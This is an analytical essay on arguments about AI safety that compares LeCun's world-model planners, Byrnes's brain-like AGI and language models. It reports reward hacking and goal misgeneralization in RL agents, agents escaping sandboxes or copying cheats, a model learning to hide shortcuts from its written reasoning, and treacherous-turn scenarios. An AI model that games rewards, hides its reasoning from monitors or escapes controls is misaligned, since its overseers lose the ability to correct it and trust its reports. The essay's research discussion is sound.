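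LeCun's paper requires the cost module to stay fixed so that the system can't drift towards bad behaviour, but the module's inputs could still change. If it reads the world model's internal summaries and experience changes what those summaries mean, a fixed detector for human pain might end up detecting something else. Byrnes raised this in the discussion under his post and wrote that he was confused about how it was supposed to work. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing the world model before they added the safety components, but an AGI would presumably go on learning.

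A reader proposed updating the upper levels of the world model very slowly, perhaps with little change over any five-year period, so that people and their safety tools could keep up. This might work, but it would remove much of the benefit of a machine that learns all the time.

### Leaving out dangerous drives and copying kind ones

LeCun also argues that machines would not want to take over. He thinks people seek power because evolution made us social animals with hierarchies. Orangutans, he says, are intelligent but not social, so they have no urge to dominate, and a machine would have none unless somebody built it in. In *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*, Perrigo suggested to him that this difference is why humans are the dominant species and orangutans are not. LeCun answered that AI systems would be subservient because we set their goals.

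Hawkins makes a fuller version of this argument in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. He regards intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, which the neocortex does in humans. He argues that such a model, like a map, has no goals. The drives that make people dangerous come from older parts of the brain, in his view, and engineers could build a neocortex without them.

This argument is sound for a model on its own, since the ability to predict things accurately doesn't produce jealousy or ambition. But a model on its own doesn't do anything, so its builders have to add goals to get work out of the machine, as Hawkins accepts. Russell's coffee example then becomes relevant again, because anything with a goal has a reason to seek power, even if leaving out the old brain removes the specifically human reasons.

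Other researchers hope to copy part of the old brain. Some mechanism in the brain makes most people kind at least some of the time. If neuroscientists identified it, engineers could try to write it into the reward function of a brain-like AGI. Byrnes often makes this argument. Such a machine would have an advantage over a completely new design because a working example already exists.

He doesn't think the argument is conclusive. For all he knows, kindness may also require growing up in a human body, among people and at human speed, which would be impractical for an AI. Sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, so those drives and good treatment are not enough to make a mind kind. Ordinary people also have selfish drives and sometimes act on them, so even a faithful copy of the mechanism might produce a machine no better than we are, and perhaps much more powerful. The human example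 suggests that a kind machine is probably possible, but somebody could build an unkind one before anybody finds the mechanism.

### What AMI Labs has published about safety

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is well placed to replace some of these arguments with evidence. On its website, it promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails" and lists healthcare, robotics and industrial control among the uses where safety really matters. It doesn't describe any particular guardrail there or explain how it would test one.

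At the All In conference in September 2026, AMI's co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company would talk about its work when it was ready. He later said it had no plans to announce products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. Research connected with the company does appear in public, and French Tech Journal (2026), which tracks it, describes several papers from early October on planning and robot control. One project, RoboJEPA, scaled a predictor up to 8 billion parameters and related computing power to planning performance. Such work measures ability rather than safety, though it could matter for safety because a guardrail can't be better than the predictions it checks.

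LeCun told Manyika that unpublished advances aren't research, because "you can fool yourself", and that he has seen this happen in industrial laboratories. By that standard, AMI's claim about safety isn't yet a research result. The company is less than a year old and has no finished system to test, so the lack of a published result doesn't suggest that it is hiding a fault.

His favourite comparison, with airliners, also supports making systems safe through testing rather than by design. He told TIME that airliners became safe through decades of "fine tuning and careful engineering", and an editor's note added that thousands of passengers died during that process. He meant fine-tuning in the ordinary sense, but the process he described is much closer to how developers are improving language models than to safety by design.

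### Describing a language model by its intentions

Suppose nobody had yet built a language model and its inventor was describing the design. It would learn from a vast amount of human writing how people reason, apologise, keep promises and look after one another. People would then rate its answers, and training would favour the helpful, honest and harmless ones. A penalty would stop it from drifting too far from the writing it started with. It would have no hunger, fear or body to protect, and it would write out its reasoning in ordinary language for anyone to check. If asked about the risks, the inventor could reply that training rewards only good answers.

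This is a fair account of what developers intend, and it sounds at least as safe as LeCun's account of his own system. Unbuilt designs generally sound good, as nuclear engineers found with what they called paper reactors. The audience could not know that some agents would copy their teammates' cheating, or that penalizing a model's written reasoning would teach it to leave its shortcuts out of that reasoning.

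In his Harvard slides, LeCun treats language models and his own proposed architecture unequally. He lists the factual errors, logical errors and toxicity that people found by using language models, and a few slides later he lists the properties his architecture is supposed to have.

LeCun's architecture does have a real advantage. His planner would apply its guardrails to every plan as it chose what to do, whereas a language model is trained before people use it, and developers have to hope that the training carries over to new requests. However, developers can also add a check of this kind to a language model.

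In the table below, an empty cell means that nobody has a system to measure.

| System | Design intention | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Helpful, honest and harmless | Four models working as agents without an added guard scored 64 to 77 out of 100 for keeping to safety rules (Zhao and colleagues). Claude Mythos 5.2 went outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios. |
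| Small parking planners with a world model | Park without hitting anything, leaving the area or jackknifing | 87 unsafe runs in 288 with a penalty, none in 288 with a strict check (Kim and colleagues) |
| LeCun's objective-driven AI at human level | Pursue only the goals people set, within guardrails | |
| Hawkins's neocortical machine | Model the world without the drives of the old brain | |
| Brain-like AGI with copied social instincts | Care about people as kind humans do | |

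The parking planners are related to LeCun's proposal, but they only park, so neither their 87 failures nor their clean run shows whether an objective-driven AGI would be safe. Filling the third empty cell with evidence from humans has a similar problem, because the measurements would come from people with human bodies and upbringings.

The numbers in the first row aren't comparable with each other either. Zhao and colleagues scored how well agents kept to the rules during computer tasks, while Anthropic counted departures from a sandbox. But developers can work to improve both results. When Zhao and colleagues added a guard that could send a risky action back for revision, the safety scores of all four models rose. One model's safety score rose from 64 to 75, while its task completion score fell from 86 to 77. In a household simulation, the same guard raised one model's rate of confirmed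 safe successes from 20 to 33 percent and lowered another's from 28 to 21. Nobody can yet measure how much LeCun's guardrails would reduce an AGI's usefulness.

### What a design can rule out

A design argument is most convincing when it shows that a system lacks the cause of a fault. People who work on language models worry about the "Waluigi effect", in which a model trained to play a well-behaved character slips into playing its opposite. Byrnes considers this irrelevant to the systems he studies because they don't learn by imitating characters in text, and he doesn't need a test to reach that conclusion.

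LeCun's planner has a similar advantage because it ranks its options by predicted cost, so it can't ignore a prediction, though it can still act on a wrong one. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that the agents they tested often changed their actions after reading a prediction of risk without making those actions safer. On the computer tasks, the agents changed course in 88 to 95 percent of the cases where they had asked for a prediction, but safety improved in at most 20 percent of the cases the researchers assessed. The guard still provided some benefit even when the researchers corrupted the predictions.

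Yoshua Bengio takes this approach further in *Introducing LawZero*, which proposes a "Scientist AI" with no agency and no memory that would estimate how likely another system's action is to cause harm. If it really kept nothing from one question to the next, it couldn't pursue a scheme over several weeks. Vaid found that a fresh agent was much less likely to carry on a predecessor's cheating, which is some evidence that removing memory helps. But the argument covers only the Scientist AI, and the agent it checks could still remember and plan.

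Arguments that a fault must occur need the same care. In his Harvard slides, LeCun argued that language models are "doomed" and can't be made factual, non-toxic or controllable. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none. LeCun wrote that this couldn't be fixed without a major redesign. Two years later, the unguarded agents tested by Zhao and colleagues used about 135,000 tokens on an average computer task and scored between 84 and 90 out of 100 for task completion. Even if the agents had written only a tenth of those tokens themselves, their chance of being correct under the formula, at that error rate, would be less than one in 700,000.

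The algebra is correct, but it assumes every mistake is permanent. An agent can recover by running its program, seeing an error and rewriting the faulty line, and the formula has no term for that. This fits the exception LeCun now makes for coding and mathematics, where a model can often check its own work.

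## Design arguments that make unbuilt systems look more dangerous

LeCun argued that language models were bound to fail, and working agents made it possible to see what his formula had left out. Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI will be dangerous unless somebody invents a way to prevent it, but no working system exists to check his argument against. He expects brain-like AGI to lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies. In February 2026, Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, asked Byrnes for the probability that AI brings about doom, and Byrnes said it would be 90 percent if he had to pick a number.

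### From impressive actions to ruthlessness

Byrnes laid out the argument in *Foom & Doom 2* and condensed it in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The argument begins with an AI that can do something impressive by itself, such as running a growing company for years or founding a new branch of science. An AI that acted at random would almost never manage this, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

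Language models get most of their ability by directly copying people. They learn what people tend to do in a great many situations and do the same. Most of the people they copy aren't ruthless, so they usually aren't either. Brain-like AGI would do none of this direct copying. It would use goal-directed search, which Byrnes calls consequentialism, to find actions that will bring about a particular result. It would search both by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning (RL), and by planning, which compares the predicted results of its options.

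A search of this kind ignores anything the score leaves out. In Byrnes's reply to LeCun, this is how a reward for making people happy could lead to giving them heroin. He calls such algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they pursue even a harmless-sounding goal by any means available. A penalty for lying becomes a penalty for getting caught, because nobody can penalise a lie they haven't noticed. He says that people who built RL agents before language models became dominant know this from experience.

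Byrnes argues that a clever machine with no social drives wouldn't learn decency by watching people. In Byrnes's example, an observer without such drives sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. She learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and she will join it if she wants some. Nothing she sees makes her want to be like Ahmed, just as watching a waterfall doesn't make anyone want to jump off a cliff. Understanding Ahmed's feelings wouldn't change this, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking. Most people want to fit in with others, and Byrnes thinks this leads them to mistake a special feature of human brains for a general feature of minds.

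He also considers sticking with language models. If they keep relying on imitation, he expects that they will never get far beyond what humans already know, and that somebody will build another kind of system that can. If developers change them to rely on search, he expects them to become ruthless too. He concludes that superintelligence will get its power from search in either case.

### What theory can settle without tests

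When Byrnes says that superintelligence would differ from today's language models, the optimist interrupts to say that he has no evidence. Byrnes answers that there is "no evidence either way, at least no evidence of that type". This is a fair reply, because Claude's good behaviour doesn't test a machine that works differently, and Byrnes doesn't treat the lack of tests as evidence against that machine.

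Byrnes thinks theory can still decide the matter, because we can often tell what an algorithm will do from how it works. A* is a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, and we can predict that it will look for short routes without studying chatbots. According to Byrnes, grouping language models with RL agents because both are "AI" is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

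A*, however, is a short program that anyone can read, while brain-like AGI is a family of programs that nobody has written. The reward function, the part that matters most for safety, is still unspecified. Theory gives good reason to think that a powerful search will exploit a badly chosen reward, but much weaker reason to think that the people who build the machine will choose badly.

Thane Ruthenis made a related claim in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023). He wrote that the traditional fears about AGI concern systems that can understand the world and plot to change it, as humans can. If language models don't plot, he argued, this shows only that they belong to a different class. He compared studying them to studying gorilla neurology to win a debate on moral philosophy against a human. He accepted that developers could make language models a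 thousand times larger without ending the world. But he thought the properties that made them safe also limited their abilities, so removing that limit would also make them unsafe.

A commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, called "nearly no data" an overstatement. He agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about more powerful systems, but said that researchers can also run careful experiments on current models, for instance by deliberately making one misaligned and studying it. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate. He accepted that current training provides some evidence about how optimisation and reinforcement shape a system, but maintained that an AGI needn't have the same limits as today's models.

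His concession is broad because Byrnes's argument is about how reward shapes a system. In Google's accidental experiment, a penalty for shortcuts mostly taught a model to stop mentioning them, which looks very much like "don't get caught". A pessimist who cites this result must also accept the encouraging results from language models, such as the fall from 39 to 3 percent in Anthropic's sandbox tests.

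### Mitigations that exist and mitigations that might

Byrnes compares language models that have mitigations with a brain-like AGI that has none. He defends the comparison by saying that his claim is conditional. He predicts ruthlessness "in the absence of yet-to-be-invented techniques", and he gives reasons why each existing technique would fail.

The obvious way to design the reward is to collect human ratings of the machine's behaviour, train a network to predict them and use its predictions as the reward. Byrnes argues that this works on language models because the training is gentle. It favours some of the model's existing habits over others, and a penalty for drifting keeps the model close to where it started. If developers train the model harder, it produces nonsense that the network rates highly, such as the word "bean" over and over. This does no harm, because the model has become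 less capable. In brain-like AGI, reinforcement learning has to build all the machine's abilities from nothing, so the training can't be gentle. A highly capable machine would then be looking for flaws in the ratings.

Developers might also ask a weaker, trusted AI to supervise the stronger one. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months planning a new company. A supervisor that hasn't learned what the AI learned in those months can't judge the AI's individual decisions. If the supervisor does learn it all, the new ideas may change its motives too.

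Researchers could try to read the machine's thoughts. Byrnes expects that if they found it scheming and started again from scratch, the same training would produce the same result. If they trained it not to show signs of scheming, they would teach it to hide those signs. He also recommends setting traps, but only as a check, because a clever machine might recognise them.

Few people who warn about unbuilt systems examine the remedies in this much detail. But arguments about remedies are design arguments too, and it's hard to rank mitigations without testing them. Vaid found that marking cheats as rejected didn't reliably stop other agents from copying them, whereas two warnings from honest agents stopped nearly all the copying in one of his set-ups. Someone reasoning from the design alone could easily have guessed that marking the cheats would work better than the warnings.

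Even if every known mitigation would fail, the conditional claim doesn't lead directly to a forecast. Let p be the probability that people find a technique that works and use it in time. Then

P(ruthless) = P(ruthless | no technique) · (1 − p) + P(ruthless | technique) · p

Someone who accepts Byrnes's claim completely would set the first conditional probability to 1. If a technique that works prevents ruthlessness by definition, the second is 0, and the expression reduces to 1 − p. The argument about algorithms doesn't determine p, so arguing for a high probability of disaster requires a separate forecast of what researchers will do.

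Byrnes has reasons to set p low. He guesses that perhaps a thousand times more money and effort goes into making RL agents powerful than into making them safe. But he also thinks a solution probably exists, and that the human genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. He is looking for those lines and reports gradual progress.

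His scenario thus assumes that researchers solve one open problem, how the brain learns, which makes the machine powerful, but not another, how the brain makes most people kind. The difference in funding makes this order plausible, but much of the danger comes from this assumption about what researchers will do.

Language models would look worse under the same rule. Without preference training, monitors and sandboxes, a language model is a network that continues text, sometimes incoherently or rudely, and few companies would put it in front of customers. Byrnes would still expect it to be safer than a brain-like AGI without safety measures, because it imitates people, and he may be right. But that AGI should then be compared with this network rather than with Claude.

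### Gradual change and early failures

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes wrote that Greenblatt sees the shift from MuZero to language models as continuous, and called this view baffling. Greenblatt replied in the comments that this wasn't an accurate paraphrase. He agrees that the two kinds of system can differ greatly for alignment purposes, but he expects many or most safety techniques to carry over. These include training on human preferences, methods for interpreting a network's internals, and control, which means limiting the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned.

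He also expects developers to move gradually from one kind to the other, probably by making a language model one component of a system like MuZero. They would have a worse version of that type of AGI before they had a full one.

Byrnes doubts preference training and mind-reading for the reasons given above, and neither man can test the point yet. Control is easier to assess, because a sandbox, a spending limit or an off switch works in much the same way however the AI learned. At least some of these measures should therefore transfer, but they may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents escaped their controls. Greenblatt's hybrid is perhaps the more serious difficulty for Byrnes, because it would contain both imitation and search, and Byrnes's argument is clearest about systems that rely on only one.

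A commenter on the ruthlessness post expanded on the idea that early versions would work badly. The commenter expected new systems to make mistakes in public for several years, customers to refuse to buy unsafe ones, and developers to learn to fix them, as they have with language models. But Byrnes predicted in his interview with Liron that the new paradigm would go from near obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, or even less.

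Byrnes also thinks that the usual cycle of finding and fixing faults breaks down when a machine can plan a treacherous turn, behaving well until it can betray people successfully. Developers can't train away something that happens only once. This objection is strong against a machine clever enough to wait, but a weaker one would be more likely to betray people too soon and fail, which would warn everybody. Byrnes says that the lack of a weak scheming AI to experiment on doesn't hold him up. That may be true for his own research, but the developers he criticizes for neglect might find such an AI very persuasive.

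Developers train Claude to have a certain personality. One commenter gave better than even odds that continuing this character training as the model learns would produce AIs that are both capable and nice. Byrnes replied that a machine that invents one new field after another must keep changing its weights. He thinks an objective must determine which changes to keep, and that over time this objective displaces the niceness that came from human text. The commenter answered that every round of learning could include character training.

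A toy calculation shows what this might achieve. Suppose each round replaces 1 percent of whatever determines the AI's behaviour. After 500 rounds, the original training accounts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, much as Byrnes fears. But if a tenth of every round is character training, the share due to character training approaches 10 percent instead of zero. Real networks don't divide up so neatly, and nobody knows whether a tenth would be enough. The trainers would also have to tell good character from a performance of it, which raises the problem of the undetected lie again.

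Another possible reply is that a planner maximises its own estimate of how good a plan is, rather than anything in the world directly. A planner that doesn't guard against mistakes in that estimate will choose plans that exploit them. One commenter pointed out that this would also ruin the planner's ordinary work, so developers will have to fix it to build anything useful. The fix might also make it harder for a machine to satisfy a goal such as honesty by fooling itself. Something similar happened in Kim and colleagues' parking experiments, where the strict check both prevented violations and led to more successful parking. The experiments are modest evidence because the cars were simulated, but they show that safety and ability don't always conflict.

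Several readers asked how Byrnes knew that imitation and search were the only possibilities. He replied that if another general approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. That isn't very reassuring, because he also told Liron that people in AI safety in the 2010s were thinking about planning and RL, and were more pessimistic as a result. Someone making his argument in 2015 might well have listed only search and left out imitation, which turned out to power the most successful AI systems of the next decade.

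### The mathematics of 2026

Byrnes's case against relying on language models depends on the premise that imitation can't "figure things out way beyond the human-created training data". Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this premise because their answers aren't in the data.

In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). By the summer, OpenAI had used an unreleased model to solve ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where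 a certain function equals zero, but had raised the proven share of zeros that obey it from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent.

These results rule out the simple reading of the premise, that a language model can only give back what people have already written. They also count against Ruthenis's version. He predicted that such models would not produce "stellar scientific discoveries where they autonomously invent whole new fields". Models have since made notable discoveries, although solving an old problem isn't the same as inventing a field. He also described the limit on ability and the limit on danger as the same limit, so a model that overcame one would overcome the other. Yet Claude Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier models at finding software bugs and left its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. This suggests that, at least in tests, ability can rise while this kind of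 misbehaviour falls.

Byrnes had already narrowed his own premise. In February he told Liron that he used to say language models would plateau, but that this was never the right word, because chess engines, too, keep improving at chess. He admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can do. But he still denied that they could accumulate knowledge as humanity has. He didn't think millions of them sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new data would develop science and technology from scratch.

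In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), Byrnes predicts that if developers removed every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data and then gave it linear algebra textbooks, it couldn't build on what it read. He reasons that the ideas depend on one another. To understand eigenvectors, for example, a reader must first understand matrices and how to multiply them. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and its weights don't change between tokens, so it has to make sense of the whole subject again within those layers each time. A student's brain changes as she studies, which lets her later understand sentences she couldn't understand at first.

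A critic in the same discussion agreed that current models would fail this test, but did not agree that future models must fail it too. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can perform up to about L × T steps in sequence, because it reads what it has written. It could learn to write explanations that its own early layers can easily use. Byrnes replied that such explanations are only a longer textbook. Another reader found Byrnes's argument fairly convincing and expected the critic's method to be extremely inefficient.

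Byrnes says nobody has run this experiment. It would be expensive, but developers could run it with existing technology, so it is a much better test of the disagreement than another argument about sealed boxes. The proofs of 2026 are not a substitute, because the models that found them had been trained on decades of human mathematics. In comments written between March and August, Byrnes maintained that language models had not brought new conceptual frames to mathematics. A list of solved problems can't settle this, because it doesn't show whether any of the proofs introduced an idea that mathematicians will build on.

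Some people at Anthropic expect the remaining limit to be overcome. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that continual learning may not be as difficult as it seems, and reports that the researcher Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. Byrnes's critic argued separately that AI might automate AI research without ever passing the linear algebra test, because so much useful work remains within existing fields. If so, language models could transform the world while staying on the safer side of Byrnes's line.

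### How much of the work reinforcement learning does

Byrnes would worry more about language models if more of their ability came from RL, but he warns against measuring RL's contribution by the computing power it uses, because RL extracts little information from each long attempt. He cites research finding that models trained with RL on checkable tasks rarely produce an answer that the pretrained model wouldn't produce in a thousand tries. That puts RL's contribution at about log₂ 1000, or ten bits, whereas he credits pretraining with hundreds or thousands. He isn't sure how far to trust such papers, because their authors work outside the leading companies and may not know the latest methods.

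RL that contributes ten bits on a short problem can also contribute many more on a long one. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time. If RL raises this to 99 percent, it contributes just under one bit per step, but the chance of getting all 100 right rises from about 10⁻³⁰ to 37 percent. This ignores the ability to correct mistakes, which would help both versions. Companies now use language models for long tasks, so Byrnes's estimate that imitation supplies 99 percent of their competence may be too high for the most important work.

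Byrnes has a theory of how more RL would change a model's character. In his account, pretraining produces some decent behaviour that stays decent, some that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and much that is incoherent or grumpy. Preference training removes much of the incoherence and grumpiness, but it can't separate the two kinds of decent behaviour because they look the same to raters. Training on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, which favours betrayal. Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate between competence and trustworthiness. He thinks developers can reduce how much trustworthiness is lost for a given gain in competence, but doubts that they can eliminate the loss.

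Anthropic's sandbox results suggest that the safety risks of persistence can be greatly reduced. However, a model that had learned to wait for a better opportunity to misbehave would also score well, and Mythos 5.2 often treated the sandbox as a possible test. OpenAI's results with GPT-6.1 Astra were less encouraging, because the model was more persistent than its predecessor and did worse on two safety evaluations.

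The mathematical results therefore challenge Byrnes's contrast whether imitation or RL explains them. If imitation accounts for them, it extends much further than he seems to have expected, and the decency that comes with it may too. If RL accounts for a large part of them, language models already combine human imitation with substantial goal-directed search, so tests of their behaviour provide some evidence about how search affects an AI. In either case, the results don't show that brain-like AGI would be safe, because it would lack the underlying training on human text.

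Byrnes says he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model entirely on checkable tasks, with no pretraining, and the result wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if RL had changed a model so much that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and it still behaved decently. He might also be confused by evidence that RL had produced answers that had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in the pretrained model, even with the best methods of drawing them out. He adds that confusion would be a weaker reaction than changing his mind. Still, researchers could look for all of these findings in systems trained with today's methods, without waiting for anyone to build a brain-like AGI.

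## Evidence from reinforcement learning agents and human brains

Researchers can also learn something about brain-like AGI from existing systems that share parts with it. Reinforcement learning (RL) agents that play video games learn the way brain-like AGI would, some robot planners choose actions the way it would, and human brains do both. A result from one of these systems carries over to brain-like AGI only if it depends on the shared part, so the table lists what each system shares with brain-like AGI and what it lacks.

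| Relative | What it shares with brain-like AGI | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing RL agents | A reward function shapes everything they do, and many have an actor and a critic | Human breadth, learning after training ends and, in many cases, planning |
| World-model planners | They predict the results of actions and search for the best plan | Human breadth and desires of their own, since people supply each goal |
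| Human brains | The learning and decision principles themselves, and the breadth | A reward function that engineers wrote |

### The boat and the coin

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an RL agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

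This is specification gaming, and it fits Byrnes's argument well. The score did not reward finishing the race, so training did not push the agent to finish. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who wrote the post and later helped to found Anthropic, suggested having such an agent copy human players, since nearly all of them would try to complete the course. Byrnes would agree that copying helps, but he expects brain-like AGI to do without it. Amodei and Clark also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, so the failure may have been easy to fix once someone noticed it.

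An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

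An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, so the later agent's score is not by itself good evidence that it wants coins.

Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic agent whose two parts learned different wrong goals. In 950 images from the game, the critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to other places, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been following the critic, it would have stayed by the wall, but it carried on to the right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The reward code was correct throughout, so nobody could have learned from reading it what the agent would pursue. This is evidence against the hope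 that a brain-like AGI can be made safe just by putting the right thing in its reward function.

Placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But those researchers already knew which two goals they had to tell apart.

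*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a training method that depends less on how common such levels are. Suppose one training level in 1,000 has its coin in an unusual place. An agent that ignores coins loses at most 0.1 percent of its average reward, so training on average reward does little to correct this. But the agent's regret on that level, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is as large as it can be. Training that minimizes the worst regret therefore concentrates on the rare level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can persist when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the minimax regret policy.

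The CoinRun agent had stopped learning before its test, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep learning. If the AGI reached the wall and received no reward, δ would be negative and the critic would lower its estimate for the wall. This process might correct many wrong goals, as long as the first mistake was not disastrous and the AGI did not prevent the correction. In both cases, though, a good training score doesn't show which goal the agent has learned.

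### Counting only the failures

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepMind's list of such behaviour, which then had about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hold the hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

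DeepMind's researchers built the list from earlier lists and from examples that other people sent in. People send in failures like the agent that flipped the block, not the agents that stacked it correctly. Sixty failures would be a failure rate of 10 percent if 600 agents were trained, but 0.1 percent if 60,000 were. The list doesn't include the number of agents trained, so it gives no failure rate, and adding more examples won't produce one. The count has risen to over 70 in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. Byrnes's appeal to the experience of people who built RL agents has the same weakness, because a boat going round in circles on fire is much easier to remember than one that finished the race.

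The list is better evidence of how varied loopholes are. Designers can close a loophole they see, but 60 unrelated examples make it hard to believe that they will foresee every one. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Even an accurate failure rate for the agents of 2020 could therefore underestimate the rate for an AGI. They also point out that the same inventiveness produced Move 37, the move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that surprised human Go experts. Krakovna considers the evidence for specification gaming strong, but according to AI Impacts she finds the theoretical arguments that AI systems will be goal-directed inconclusive.

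### Planning with a flawed model

V-JEPA 2, the video-trained world model that picked up and placed objects, has no reward function. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) explains that an operator gives the robot a picture of the desired result, and the planner looks for the actions that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T) − z_goal‖₁

P is the model's prediction of the scene after T actions, z_goal is its summary of the goal picture, and the bars measure the distance between them. The planner tries many random action sequences, keeps those with the lowest distance, samples new ones around them and repeats. It finally returns the average of the best sequences, and the robot carries out the first action and then plans again. This objective has no guardrail, so a plan that knocks over a cup on the way is rated no worse for it unless the cup spoils the final picture.

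A search like this can exploit errors in the model as well as gaps in the cost. *Specification gaming examples in AI* includes an early case in which an agent practised inside its own learned model of a video game. It found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the model from ever shooting a fireball, but these were of little use in the actual game.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners fail in this way. They tested three released world models that plan much as V-JEPA 2 does, but not V-JEPA 2 itself. They let each planner search for its usual number of rounds and ran the plan from every round in a simulator. In one task, the agent had to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The plans solved 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.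 The planner had found good plans and then replaced them with worse ones that had a lower predicted cost.

Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had already solved, and the other six lost at most 8 percent. Unlike DeepMind's list, these figures include the total number of combinations tested, and they show that the problem is common but far from universal.

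Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the predicted cost of a plan a as

C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a)

where ε is the model's optimism about that plan. A planner can lower the left side by finding a better plan or by finding one about which the model is too optimistic. In a simulated maze, the first 10 steps of optimisation reduced the true error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, and optimism had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote, gives a similar explanation: the planner proposes actions unlike those in the training data, and the model's predictions for them can be badly wrong.

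There is now direct evidence that a search finds the mistakes in a learned score, as critics of LeCun's planner feared. But when this happened, the agent ended up on the wrong side of a wall or dropped a cube in the wrong place, which looks nothing like ruthless behavior.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish two reasons a planner may choose a dangerous plan. Either the cost function omits the danger, or the world model underestimates a danger that the cost function includes. The boat in the lagoon is like the first case, and the agent behind the wall is like the second. A better world model would help the agent behind the wall, but it would only make the boat circle more efficiently. Byrnes defines brain-like AGI as highly competent, so it must already have overcome most errors of the second kind. His warning is about the first kind, on which the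 planning experiments provide little evidence.

They are more relevant to LeCun's guardrails, which depend on accurate predictions, and here the remedies are encouraging. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer which actions would have produced the predicted scenes, then penalised plans whose actions didn't match. On the door task, this raised success from 39 to 76 percent, and the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52 to 10 percent. Planning took at most 3.1 percent longer on the tasks where they measured it. Much of the original trouble came from faulty position labels in the training data, and correcting those worked slightly better than the penalty. Letting the agent make a second plan after the first had failed brought success to 88 percent under the task's usual rules, which stop each search early, but a second plan is only useful if the first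 did no lasting harm.

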